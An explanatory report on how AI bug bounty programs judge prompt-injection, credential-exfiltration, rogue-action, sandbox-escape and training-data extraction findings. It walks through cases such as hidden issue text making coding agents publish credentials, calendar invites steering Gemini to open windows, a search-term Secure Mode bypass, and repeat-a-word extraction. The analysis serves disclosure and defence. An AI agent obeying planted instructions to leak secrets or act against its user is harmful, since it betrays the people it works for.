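Google published its first AI criteria on October 26, 2023, as part of its existing bounty. It grouped them mainly by technique: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, manipulation of a model, misleading inputs, and model theft. For each group, Google described which scenarios qualified. A hidden backdoor in a model, for example, counted only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. An input that reliably fooled a model counted if the model served as a security control, but not if there was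 no realistic path to harm. Google also accepted findings outside these groups if they were clearly valid security or abuse issues.

The criteria belonged to the abuse program, which also covered problems such as fake reviews on Google Maps. Kotsovinos and Flynn announced in October 2025 that Google was moving AI issues into a separate program with one set of rules. A single panel now reviews all the reports. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that the panel will pay the highest reward available "across the abuse and security tables", so researchers no longer risk a lower reward for misclassifying a borderline finding. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers must also verify their own reports and explain the threat in plain language.

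SecurityWeek describes eight kinds of findings that the new program accepts. The first six rows below use Google's names, as given in *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, and the last two use descriptions.

| Category | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Attacks that modify a victim's account or data |
| Sensitive data theft | Leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval |
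| Phishing enablement | Persistent web code that an attacker injects into a Google-branded page other users see, if it makes a convincing lure and carries no warning about user-generated content |
| Model theft | Extraction of a model's parameters |
| Context manipulation | Lasting changes to a victim's AI environment that need little action by the victim |
| Access control bypass | Data exfiltration from resources that should not be accessible |
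| Unauthorized use of features | Switching on server-side features without permission |
| Denial of service | Persistent disruption of a service |

Most of these categories describe what an attacker achieves, which now matters more than the technique. In 2023 a researcher had to show that an injection was of a qualifying type, such as one the victim couldn't see. The theft of a developer's keys through Antigravity fits the second category well, whether the agent sends the keys by opening a page or by loading an image.

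Google sorts the products into three tiers that determine reward size. The middle tier included Jules, an earlier coding agent, so coding tools were in scope. Antigravity came out about six weeks after the program opened, and Google has since rewarded at least one report on it. The known-issue exclusion therefore seems to be the main reason the November findings couldn't earn a reward.

Some AI flaws belong elsewhere. Google added reward categories for AI features to its separate Chrome bounty in 2025.

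In 2026 Google changed several related programs, though apparently not the categories of the AI program. SecurityWeek reports that Google cut some Chrome rewards, which some researchers say fell to a tenth of their former size, and began to phase out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions. The October pause in the open-source bounty covers vulnerabilities in the projects themselves. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google may still accept some of these through its Cloud bounty if they affect Cloud products. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

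### Why Google paid for a Secure Mode bypass

Antigravity has a stricter setting called Secure Mode, which limits network access, stops agents from writing outside the project folder, and runs their commands in a sandbox. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how the company Pillar Security got around Secure Mode.

The flaw was in Antigravity's file search, which passed the agent's search term to another program without checking it. That program could also run files, and certain search terms could make it do so. Antigravity lets the agent create a file of commands, so an attacker's text could have the agent create one and then run it using such a search term. Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool and ran it before Secure Mode's restrictions applied.

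According to Lisichkin's timeline, Pillar submitted the report through the AI program on January 7, 2026, while CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) gives January 6. Google accepted the report on January 24, marked the flaw as fixed on February 28, and awarded a bounty on March 26.

The attack used prompt injection to make an agent run an attacker's commands, much like one of the known issues. Lisichkin doesn't say why Google paid, but the reason may be that the attack fell outside the exclusion. In a passage from the list of known issues quoted by ndevtk, Google asks researchers to file a report if code runs while the setting for automatic execution is off. Lisichkin had tested the attack with that setting off and Secure Mode on.

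This distinction is sensible. A user who keeps the default settings lets the model decide which commands are safe, and Google has warned that it may decide wrongly. Switching automatic execution off withdraws that permission. If a command runs anyway, Google can't say the user accepted the risk, because the user did what a careful person would do after reading the warning and the control Google promised failed.

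It may also have helped that Lisichkin traced the flaw to missing checks on the search term, which engineers can add without retraining Gemini, and that Google presumably hadn't known about the flaw. In Pillar's first demonstration, the researchers typed the prompt themselves, which might have counted against the report at Microsoft. But Lisichkin says the same instructions also work from a comment in a source file that a developer downloads, so the attacker could be someone else.

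A failed control doesn't fully distinguish the rewarded report from the excluded ones, though, because PromptArmor's attack also got past both the setting that kept Gemini from reading the credentials file and the list of approved sites. Both implied less protection than Secure Mode did. The setting evidently restricted the file reader but not the terminal, and the list blocked only sites that weren't on it. Still, a developer who saw these settings could reasonably have believed the credentials were safe, and nothing in the onboarding PromptArmor described required the developer to study the list.

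A second report, by ndevtk, describes how an agent in Secure Mode could edit a settings file so that Antigravity ran a command the next time the user opened the project. According to ndevtk, Microsoft's comparable editor asks for confirmation before an agent changes such a file. The finding seems to meet the condition on Google's list. ndevtk gives award amounts for three other Google findings but none for this one, so it is unclear how Google decided.

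The security company Mindgard reported another flaw soon after the launch. According to InfoWorld's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity*, an attacker can plant a malicious rule in a project, and Antigravity's agents follow it because they must always obey user-defined rules. The attack works without confirmation even in the most restrictive modes. By the reasoning above, the flaw should be eligible for a bounty, at least if Mindgard reported it before Google knew about it. Google said it was working on the problem.

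### The case for not paying

Bounties pay for information, and a report of a bug that a company's own staff have already found usually gives engineers little they can use. If Google paid for such reports, anyone could copy an entry from its public list of known issues and submit it as a finding.

Prompt injection makes this problem worse. A company that releases an agent knows in advance that hidden text will sometimes hijack it. Without an exclusion for known issues, staff would have to read every rewording of an attack until the underlying weakness was fixed. Google's pause of its open-source bounty shows that reading weak reports is a real burden.

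Publishing the list also helps users and researchers in ways that quietly rejecting reports would not. Companies often keep a flaw secret until they have a patch, but Antigravity's users could learn of the danger immediately and protect themselves. Rehberger recommends that they turn off automatic execution, approve commands by hand and disable dangerous MCP tools. Willison suggests giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that stolen credentials are of little use. Researchers can see which findings won't earn a reward before they start work on them.

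Google can refuse to pay for a report and still fix the flaw. It concedes that a flaw is real when it calls it a known issue. Microsoft made a much broader claim about Russell's Copilot findings, saying they were not vulnerabilities at all.

### What a warning doesn't do

An attacker can steal keys as easily through a documented flaw as through an undocumented one. Strictly speaking, this is an objection to releasing the product before fixing the flaw, since a bounty pays researchers, not victims. But the argument for the exclusion depends partly on the warning to users being effective.

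During setup, Google warns new Antigravity users about data exfiltration, then recommends settings that let the agent decide when to ask for human review. One of Antigravity's main features is a screen for running several agents at once and checking on them occasionally. PromptArmor considers it "extremely implausible" that people who work this way will review every action and keep sensitive data out of the agents' reach. Keeping that data out of reach is especially hard in a code editor, because credentials are often stored alongside the code.

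Cursor, a competing code editor, similarly relied on users. In August 2025 the security company Zenity showed that a customer's support ticket could make Cursor's agent steal a secret token. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* quotes Cursor's reply, "This is a known issue". Cursor advised people to review each MCP server before installing it and to connect only servers that access trusted content. A review at installation wouldn't reveal a malicious ticket that a stranger sends later. Limiting the agent to trusted content would help, but it would mean not connecting the agent to customer support at all.

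The exclusion can also keep the company from learning about problems. PromptArmor did not report its attack privately before publishing, because Google had indicated that it already knew about the risk of data exfiltration. PromptArmor also says it found three more ways to exfiltrate data that don't need the browser. Google may have known about all of these, but it may not have known that its default list of approved sites included webhook.site, an error it could fix by deleting one line.

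The effect of excluding known issues therefore depends on how broadly a company defines them. A company may know that agents can leak data after reading malicious content, which is a whole class of attacks, without knowing that its default list approves a site where anyone can collect data. A report of that specific flaw is still useful, and an engineer can fix it quickly. Anthropic seems to have accepted this distinction in October 2025, when it took up Rehberger's report of one particular route for leaking data despite the general warning in its documentation.

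Rehberger says Google began to document the issues publicly only after researchers had started to report them, but that doesn't prove Google learned about them from the reports. Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (November 20, 2025) quotes terms of use in which Google already acknowledged "certain security limitations", including data exfiltration and unauthorized code execution. Windsurf had also known about some of the flaws since May, although it is unclear whether anyone passed those reports to Google. Rehberger guesses that the launch caught Google's security team somewhat off guard.

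A narrower exclusion would keep most of the benefits. Google could refuse to pay for rewordings of a listed attack but still reward a route that its engineers hadn't recorded. It could also set an end date for each entry, after which new reports would qualify again. Researchers would then have a reason to check whether Google had made the promised fix, and Google would have a financial reason to finish it.

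### Flaws that only the company knows about

Google at least published its list of known issues. Anthropic declined to pay Ayush Paul for reporting a leak in Claude's web-reading tool, saying it had already found the flaw itself. Willison (2026) reports the refusal in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* but gives no independently checkable evidence that Anthropic already knew about the flaw. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent the claim, and companies do find many of their own bugs, but Paul had no way to learn beforehand that the work would earn nothing.

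The argument about warning users is also weaker here. In its September 2025 documentation, Anthropic told developers that the tool could open addresses from earlier search or fetch results, and that some "residual risk" of exfiltration remained. A very attentive reader might have worked out Paul's attack from the first statement, but someone chatting with Claude was unlikely to. The attack still worked when Paul used it. According to dyb in *The Read-Only Lie*, Anthropic confirmed the issue through HackerOne.

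In another case from 2026, Anthropic had better evidence that it already knew about a reported flaw. A researcher named Guan reported a hole in Claude Code's sandbox on April 3. *Even Claude agrees*, a story in The Register, includes Anthropic's reply that it had found and fixed the flaw before it received the report. The fix was in a public code repository and in a version of Claude Code released on March 31. Guan could check those dates. Users who had been exposed before the fix could also check them, but only if they knew which change to look for.

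## AI agents that act without permission

Aonan Guan, who reported the sandbox flaw that Anthropic said it had already fixed, also tested AI agents that work inside GitHub. Agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub exposed secret credentials after reading text that an outsider could have written. The companies confirmed the findings but classified them differently. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and paid $100, while Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report, then paid $500 for what it called a known limitation.

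Some AI agents have run commands that their owners never asked for. Companies now reward reports of some unauthorized actions even when no data leaks, so they have to decide what counts as permission.

### Guan's three reports

Developers on GitHub keep a project's code in a *repository*. People report problems by filing an *issue* and propose code changes by opening a *pull request*, which someone on the project normally reviews before merging. In public repositories, strangers can usually do both. A project can use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, to start an agent whenever an issue or pull request arrives. The agent may then read a stranger's text in a job that also has access to the project's credentials.

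Guan's attacks all exploited this combination. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, each agent followed instructions in the text, ran commands, and published the credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. Not every project was exposed. Guan's own account, republished as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from an outsider's copy of a repository, although some projects change that setting.

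Anthropic's tool, Claude Code Security Review, checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan put instructions in a pull request's title, and Claude posted stolen credentials as a security finding. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* dates Guan's report of the flaw to October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub access tokens. After Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 bounty in November.

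That is a very small award for a critical flaw. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked one command, and updated its documentation. In the tool's instructions, Anthropic advises people to use it only on pull requests they trust and to require a maintainer's approval before it runs on an outsider's pull request. The amount matches the documentation award in the May 2026 rules, in which Anthropic also treats most flaws in its GitHub Actions tools as non-core. Those rules came six months after Guan's award, but the match suggests that Anthropic was already paying for the new warning rather than for the severity of the theft.

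Google's Gemini CLI Action handles routine coding tasks. Guan's comments on an issue made Gemini publish its own access key. Google accepted the report through its bounty and added instructions to the system prompt. Guan pointed out to SecurityWeek that the agent still had the same tools, so a successful injection could do the same damage.

The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent required a developer to assign it an issue. Guan hid instructions in the issue that were invisible when GitHub displayed the page, so the developer saw only a harmless request. GitHub had tried to prevent leaks by filtering credentials out of the agent's environment, scanning its changes for secrets, and limiting its network connections, but the attack got past all three protections.

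GitHub closed the report as "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and said it could not reproduce the attack. According to ThreatCluster, Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to stop this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid Guan as a thank-you, but still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation".

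Guan's reply probably worked because it shifted the focus from prompt injection, which GitHub already knew about, to a protection that had failed. The Secure Mode bypass that Google rewarded in Antigravity also involved a failed protection. GitHub's payment also shows that a company can reward a known issue if it learns something from the report.

None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web, so people running older versions of the tools may never learn they are exposed. The lack of public notice is especially hard to reconcile with Anthropic's critical rating, since security teams rely on such notices to decide what to update first.

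### Google's rogue-actions category

Guan used unauthorized commands to steal credentials, but an agent can do serious harm without leaking any information. Google's rogue-actions category covers such attacks if they change the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of rogue actions in its most important products, such as Search and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 for reports of sensitive data theft in the same products, according to SecurityWeek. Google evidently considers an unauthorized change at least as serious as a leak.

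One of Google's examples is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. A stranger can then walk in, even though the attacker learns no secrets and the lock correctly follows the assistant's command. OODA Loop compares this with an earlier flaw in which a poisoned calendar event opened smart shutters and turned off the lights.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates attacks of this kind on Gemini. The attacker sends the victim an email or calendar invitation with instructions in its subject or title. When the victim asks Gemini about recent emails or upcoming meetings, Gemini reads the instructions and can act on them with the permissions the victim has given it.

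The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios on their own accounts. Gemini deleted calendar events, opened windows, switched on a boiler, and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. The researchers scored each threat by its likelihood and its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Turning off the lights counted as moderate harm, but opening a window counted as severe because a burglar could climb in. On this scale, which they adapted from a car security standard, 73% of the threats posed a high or critical risk.

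Google's definition might separate these cases in a similar way, since opening a window has a clear security impact, while turning off a lamp may be only a nuisance. But OODA Loop's description of the category also includes making an account do "something unwanted", which would cover the lamp. In another of the 14 scenarios, the attack made Gemini show the victim offensive text. Although this case involves an outside attacker and a victim, Google would probably treat it as a content issue because nothing in the victim's account changes.

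Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025, more than seven months before the new program opened. In a statement for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. Google still treated the fixes as high priority, adding filters for injected instructions, stricter handling of web addresses, and more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers estimated that such defenses could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

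Google designed the AI agent in its Chrome browser to ask the user before doing anything with a significant effect. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that breach the agent's security boundaries, including injections that cause rogue actions "without confirmation". An injection that steals data qualifies if the user had no "effective opportunity" to approve or refuse the transfer.

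### OpenAI's clauses on agents

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty would also cover an attack in which injected text made an OpenAI agent unlock a door, if the attack met the program's reproducibility threshold. Unlike Google, OpenAI doesn't require the attack to change an account or its data.

OpenAI's clause on hijacked agents also doesn't mention confirmation. Suppose hidden text makes an agent ask "Continue with the delivery?", and the user's yes unlocks the front door. A researcher could argue that the attacker tricked the agent into a harmful action, even though the user said yes. Under Google's Chrome rules, the outcome would depend on whether the question gave the user a real chance to refuse.

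The companies differ more when there is no attacker. If an agent misunderstands an ordinary request and unlocks the door, Google's category doesn't apply, because it covers only attacks. OpenAI's clause on other harmful actions could apply if the researcher showed "plausible and material harm". The report would be much stronger if the agent made the mistake reliably, in a situation that many users will face, because a single mistake would be difficult to prove and perhaps impossible to repeat.

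OpenAI's clause on disallowed actions on its own website presumably covers actions such as an agent creating accounts in bulk. The user may well have asked for this, but OpenAI hasn't permitted it. In Guan's reports and the smart lock example, by contrast, an agent acts against its own user.

### What GitHub accepts from its Copilot agent

GitHub has written the most detailed rules on unauthorized actions. Its Copilot coding agent takes on an issue, works in an environment limited to one repository, and opens a pull request for a person to review. GitHub calls that environment "the boundary we care about".

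Because steering Copilot with hidden text is not enough for a reward, GitHub explains what a researcher has to show for several parts of the product:

| Part of the product | Not eligible | Eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to repositories | The agent reads the assigned repository or runs its setup steps | The agent reaches another repository, or a secret or network resource outside the assigned one |
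| Control of the agent | Someone allowed to assign issues directs the agent, or an issue's text steers it | The agent gets around an authorization, policy or safety control |
| Code the agent writes | The agent proposes insecure or incorrect code | The agent's changes reach a protected branch without the required review |
| Changes in the user's own project | The user accepts a harmful change | Copilot applies or runs a change without the usual confirmation |
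| MCP server | A model chooses the wrong tool after reading untrusted text | The server returns data or performs an action that the user's access token doesn't allow |

A *protected branch* is a version of the code that people can change only under conditions the project has set, such as approval by a second developer. GitHub applies the same conditions to Copilot as to any human contributor.

GitHub strictly separates a model's choices from GitHub's own controls, as the row on the MCP server shows. This server lets an AI system use GitHub with a user's credentials. Some of its tools carry labels such as "read-only", but GitHub calls these advice for the AI system and does not enforce them. GitHub does enforce the access token's permissions, so a report has to show that the server let someone exceed them.

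Suppose a company develops a calendar app in a public repository and keeps customer contracts in a private one. A stranger files an issue about a broken button and hides instructions for the Copilot agent in the text. A developer then assigns the issue to Copilot.

In one version of the attack, the stranger uses hidden text to tell Copilot to weaken the app's password check. Copilot includes the change in its pull request, and a tired reviewer approves it. The attack succeeds, but the report is ineligible because Copilot stayed in its repository and its code went through the required review.

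If the hidden text instead makes Copilot copy a contract from the private repository into the public pull request, the report is eligible. The technique is the same, but Copilot has reached a repository it wasn't assigned to work in. The report would also be eligible if Copilot put the weak password check on a protected branch without waiting for the required review.

A harder case is an instruction to publish a password that the calendar project stores for its automated jobs. A stranger would then have a working password, but the agent would not have broken the rule on repository access, because the password belongs to the assigned repository. The researcher's best argument would be that GitHub tries to keep such secrets away from the agent's commands and the attack got around that control. Guan made much the same argument and received a reward, but GitHub described the payment as thanks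 for a thoughtful report and did not say that every leak of this kind qualifies.

GitHub's approach makes reports easier to judge because staff can check which repository an agent reached or whether a reviewer approved a change. The approach is less convincing when human review is the only protection left. In the first version of the attack, the company shipped the stranger's code even though all of GitHub's controls worked.

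### When a user's approval ends the company's responsibility

GitHub excludes the weak password check partly because somebody approved it. It applies the same reasoning to changes that Copilot suggests in a user's own project: "Copilot proposes; you decide." GitHub extends this rule to scripts and configuration files, which can run commands on the user's computer.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code. It accepts reports that the agent ran a command without the required permission prompt, although in May 2026 it warned that it was preparing a broad fix and would probably close many of them as duplicates. It does not accept reports about files that Claude changes in auto-accept-edits mode, in which the user lets Claude edit a folder without asking each time. If other software later runs one of those files, Anthropic considers this "the responsibility of the user" who switched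 the mode on.

This goes further than GitHub's rule, because the user never sees the particular change beforehand. Someone who allows automatic edits may also not realize that an edit can amount to running a command. If hidden text leads Claude to change a script that the computer runs every morning, the user has agreed to the edit but may not have known what it would do.

When Microsoft rejected Tenable's report in October 2025, it relied on an even broader permission, the user's Workspace Trust decision about a whole folder. In Tenable's demonstration, a file's name led Copilot Chat to instructions inside the file. Those instructions made it run a script that sent the contents of another file to an outside address. The user could trigger the attack by typing "hello", though it did not work every time.

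Copilot also asked for approval before some of its actions. Tenable objected that people may quickly approve an agent's actions without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script is a normal step in many projects. Microsoft later said it was sharing Tenable's material with its engineers, but according to Tenable's advisory, no fix will follow.

Under the three rules, users are responsible for different decisions. GitHub's user could have read the change. Anthropic's user accepted a type of action in advance, and Microsoft's user trusted a whole folder before the agent had done anything. The argument that the user agreed to the harm gets weaker as the permission gets broader.

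#### The case for holding users responsible

An agent usually can't tell whether an action is harmful without knowing what its user wants. Deleting a thousand files, for example, may be a serious mistake or exactly what the user asked for. The user is most likely to know, so it makes sense for the agent to ask them and treat a yes as permission.

A confirmation step also gives engineers something definite to build and test. Companies can't guarantee that hidden text will never influence their models, but they can make sure the software never runs a certain command until the user clicks "approve". If the command runs without that click, the company has a bug to fix, but if the user did click, the software may not need fixing.

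Companies would also have trouble running a bounty that ignored whether the user had approved the agent's action, because a researcher could write a harmful suggestion, approve it, and report the damage. Bounties for ordinary software have the same limit. Nobody expects the maker of an operating system to pay a bounty to someone who ran a malicious program after dismissing the system's warnings.

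#### How carefully people read the prompts

All of this assumes that people make a real decision when they click to approve an action. In documentation from September 2025, Anthropic told Claude Code users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." The sentence was still there in August 2026, although Anthropic had by then published strong evidence that users don't review what they approve.

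Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

A controlled study gives better evidence. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

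Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with *auto mode*, in which a separate AI model decides whether each action is safe. It had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The testers might also have been more careful with their own files than in a test environment, where mistakes would do them no harm. But the commands in the study were plainly dangerous. A real attacker would try to make a command look routine, as Tenable did with its setup script, and people would probably catch fewer of those. Even if developers were three times as careful with their own projects, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

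The evidence concerns prompts that appear dozens of times in a session, and the decline over time suggests that repetition causes much of the problem. It doesn't show that every approval is meaningless. Someone whose phone shows a prompt once a month to approve unlocking the front door may well read it.

#### When a classifier approves instead

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. Its November documentation describes a classifier that reviews actions "instead of you", and Anthropic seems to have dropped the sentence about the user's responsibility. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to people, far more than those people blocked.

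Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded on average even with permission checks switched off, so the test is a poor measure of how much protection the classifier adds.

The new default leaves a gap in the bounty rules, which Anthropic last revised in May. If hidden text causes Claude to delete a user's files and the classifier doesn't block it, the user hasn't approved the deletion. The clause on auto-accept-edits mode doesn't apply, because it covers a different mode and holds users responsible for having switched that mode on. Anthropic could call the classifier's mistake a model error, which would put the report outside a bounty for infrastructure and code, or it could treat the classifier as a security control and accept the report.

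The second answer seems better, at least for actions that Anthropic promises to block. Anthropic says it designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for it in auto mode. A researcher who gets around that rule has defeated a protection that users have reason to rely on. It is harder to justify a reward for reporting an occasional wrong judgment about an ordinary command, since Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier does not eliminate risk.

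Where a person still makes the decision, Google's phrase about an "effective opportunity" for approval gives staff a more useful test than whether the person clicked, because it lets them consider what the person could see at the time. A developer who approves "send this file to an unknown address" has had a chance to stop the theft, but the developer who assigned Guan's issue to Copilot had no such chance because GitHub's page hid the instructions.

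## Extraction of memorized training data, and Meta's rule on it

Guan's attacks made agents leak credentials they could reach through their tools. A language model can also leak text from its training data. Developers train models largely on web pages, many of which contain people's names, addresses and phone numbers. Even a chatbot with no tools or access to anyone's account may therefore give out personal information.

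Meta has the most broadly worded rule, which asks researchers to report leaks of training data. Google wants such reports only if the data is sensitive and not public, while Microsoft's rating depends on how confidential the data is. OpenAI's 2024 rules mention training data only as a subject of academic research that the company might reward.

### Reconstructing a record and detecting one

A model *memorizes* a piece of training data when training stores the text in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Training-data extraction* means recovering that text by querying the model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, although each passage appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 had also memorized the contact information of a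 researcher who had put it online, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a later post by some of the same researchers.

*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering it. If a hospital trains a model on letters from its HIV clinic, an attacker who learns that a letter about Ana was in the training data knows that she was a patient, even if the model never prints any of it. With extraction, the attacker would get the letter itself.

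*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes membership inference as a one-bit (yes-or-no) question. Extraction supports a stronger claim but is often easier in practice with language models. A long passage that matches a known document is good evidence by itself, while reliable membership inference is extremely difficult.

Extraction and membership inference are related, because someone extracting training data has to work out which parts of a model's output came from that data. This may be why Google wrote in its 2023 criteria that training-data extraction is "also called membership inference". But under those criteria Google accepts only attacks that reconstruct the data, so a researcher who merely showed that Ana's letter was in the training set would probably not qualify.

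### The 2023 ChatGPT experiment

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) had to solve two problems in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. ChatGPT rarely repeated its training data in response to existing techniques, and OpenAI kept that data secret, so the researchers had nothing to check the output against.

The researchers worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In a test with existing techniques, only 0.02% of its output consisted of long passages copied from the web. They then found that when asked to repeat a single word forever, the model would eventually stop behaving like a chatbot and print unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some came straight from the training data. With their most effective settings, copied passages made up over 5% of the output.

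To recognize copied text, the researchers combined four public datasets used to train language models, about nine terabytes in all. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched text in the datasets. They based that length on news articles written after the datasets were made, which, apart from direct quotations, never overlapped with the datasets by more than 25 tokens. They doubled that number to be safe.

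This method misses any training text that isn't in the nine terabytes. The researchers searched Google by hand for passages from 494 outputs and found matches for 150, while checking against the datasets had confirmed only 70.

Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters. They estimated that they could recover about a gigabyte with a larger budget, but they based this on how a different model had behaved.

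The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs from the attack for personal information such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and confirmed that 16.9% contained memorized personal information. When an output appeared to contain personal information, the information was real in 85.8% of cases. People chatting with ChatGPT normally would have seen far less memorized personal information.

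#### OpenAI's response

The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30, 2023, and published it on November 28, after the usual 90-day wait. OpenAI began filtering out prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT flagged requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms.

The filter was too narrow. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how the security team at Dropbox, the file storage company, used a variation to extract training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team reported it to OpenAI on January 24, 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the findings were training-data extraction vulnerabilities and had extended the filter by January 29.

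Dropbox recovered the manual for a programming tool and a passage from the Book of Genesis. This means OpenAI accepted that extraction could be a vulnerability even when the recovered text was public and harmless. Breitenbach and Wood don't mention a reward.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* had warned that a filter would patch one exploit but leave the underlying vulnerability, because the model would still have memorized the data. Extraction is like a jailbreak in this respect, and it would have a weak claim to a reward if rewards depended on whether a flaw can be fixed.

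Memorization can also be hard for a company's staff to detect. The researchers took the 1,000 longest memorized passages that ChatGPT had printed and gave it the beginning of each one to continue. It completed 3.5% correctly, while a closely related model with less chatbot training completed 75%. A reviewer who tries a few ordinary prompts and sees no copied text therefore can't rule out memorization.

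### What later models have given up

The 2023 technique worked only on ChatGPT, but other methods have since worked on newer models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Rando and colleagues used two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

The most striking recent results involve whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. In their best run for each model, they recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only long passages that nearly matched the original:

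| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies, and they aren't typical. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still under copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. They reported their findings to the four developers on September 9. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, but after 90 days the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

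*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) examines GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which refuse to recite long passages from copyrighted books when asked directly. After *fine-tuning* (further training on new examples), the models could recall text from books that were not among those examples. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) considers it well established that some commercial models have memorized enormous amounts of copyrighted material. That total may still be a small share of their training data.

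These findings would earn little under most bounty rules, because the Harry Potter novels are already on sale to anyone. The main dispute over them is about copyright, and Google excludes copyright issues from its bounty and handles them through a separate reporting channel. The findings do show that a model's refusal to recite a text is poor evidence that the text is gone from the model. They are weaker evidence that private records can be extracted, since models are much more likely to repeat text that appeared many times in their training data, and a famous novel has been copied far more often than Ana's letter from the clinic.

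### How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI treat extraction

#### Google's public-data exclusion

Google's 2023 criteria cover extraction that reconstructs items from the training data and leaks "sensitive, non-public information". They exclude extraction of "nonsensitive/public information". The exclusion makes sense because reproducing a public text such as Genesis harms nobody, and a bounty that paid for every such passage would attract an endless supply of reports.

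But the rule is hard to satisfy from outside the company. Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues showed that ChatGPT's output was training data by finding it in public datasets. Each phone number they confirmed this way was therefore already public, so Google's rule would exclude it. If a model printed a number from a private document, an outsider would find no match and couldn't easily tell it from an invented one.

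Researchers could get around this by looking for their own unpublished details, or for those of someone who had agreed to help. Google could also check a suspicious passage against its training data. In the similar case of the medical record that ChatGPT showed Uzonyi, only OpenAI could find out what had happened.

Google's 2024 review listed training data theft among the new kinds of bugs from generative AI. The press accounts of Google's October 2025 program don't list training data as a separate category, but extracting sensitive records might now count as sensitive data theft.

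#### Microsoft's ratings by confidentiality

Microsoft treats membership inference and reconstruction as separate kinds of finding, and adds two others. In *attribute inference*, an attacker who knows part of a record uses the model to work out the rest, such as a known patient's diagnosis. In *property inference*, the attacker learns something sensitive about the dataset as a whole, such as what proportion of its records belong to people with a certain disease.

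The rating depends on the type of finding and on how confidential the training data is:

| What the attacker can do | Confidential or highly confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Infer a sensitive property of the dataset | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Infer a missing attribute of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
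| Reconstruct a record | Important | Moderate | Low |

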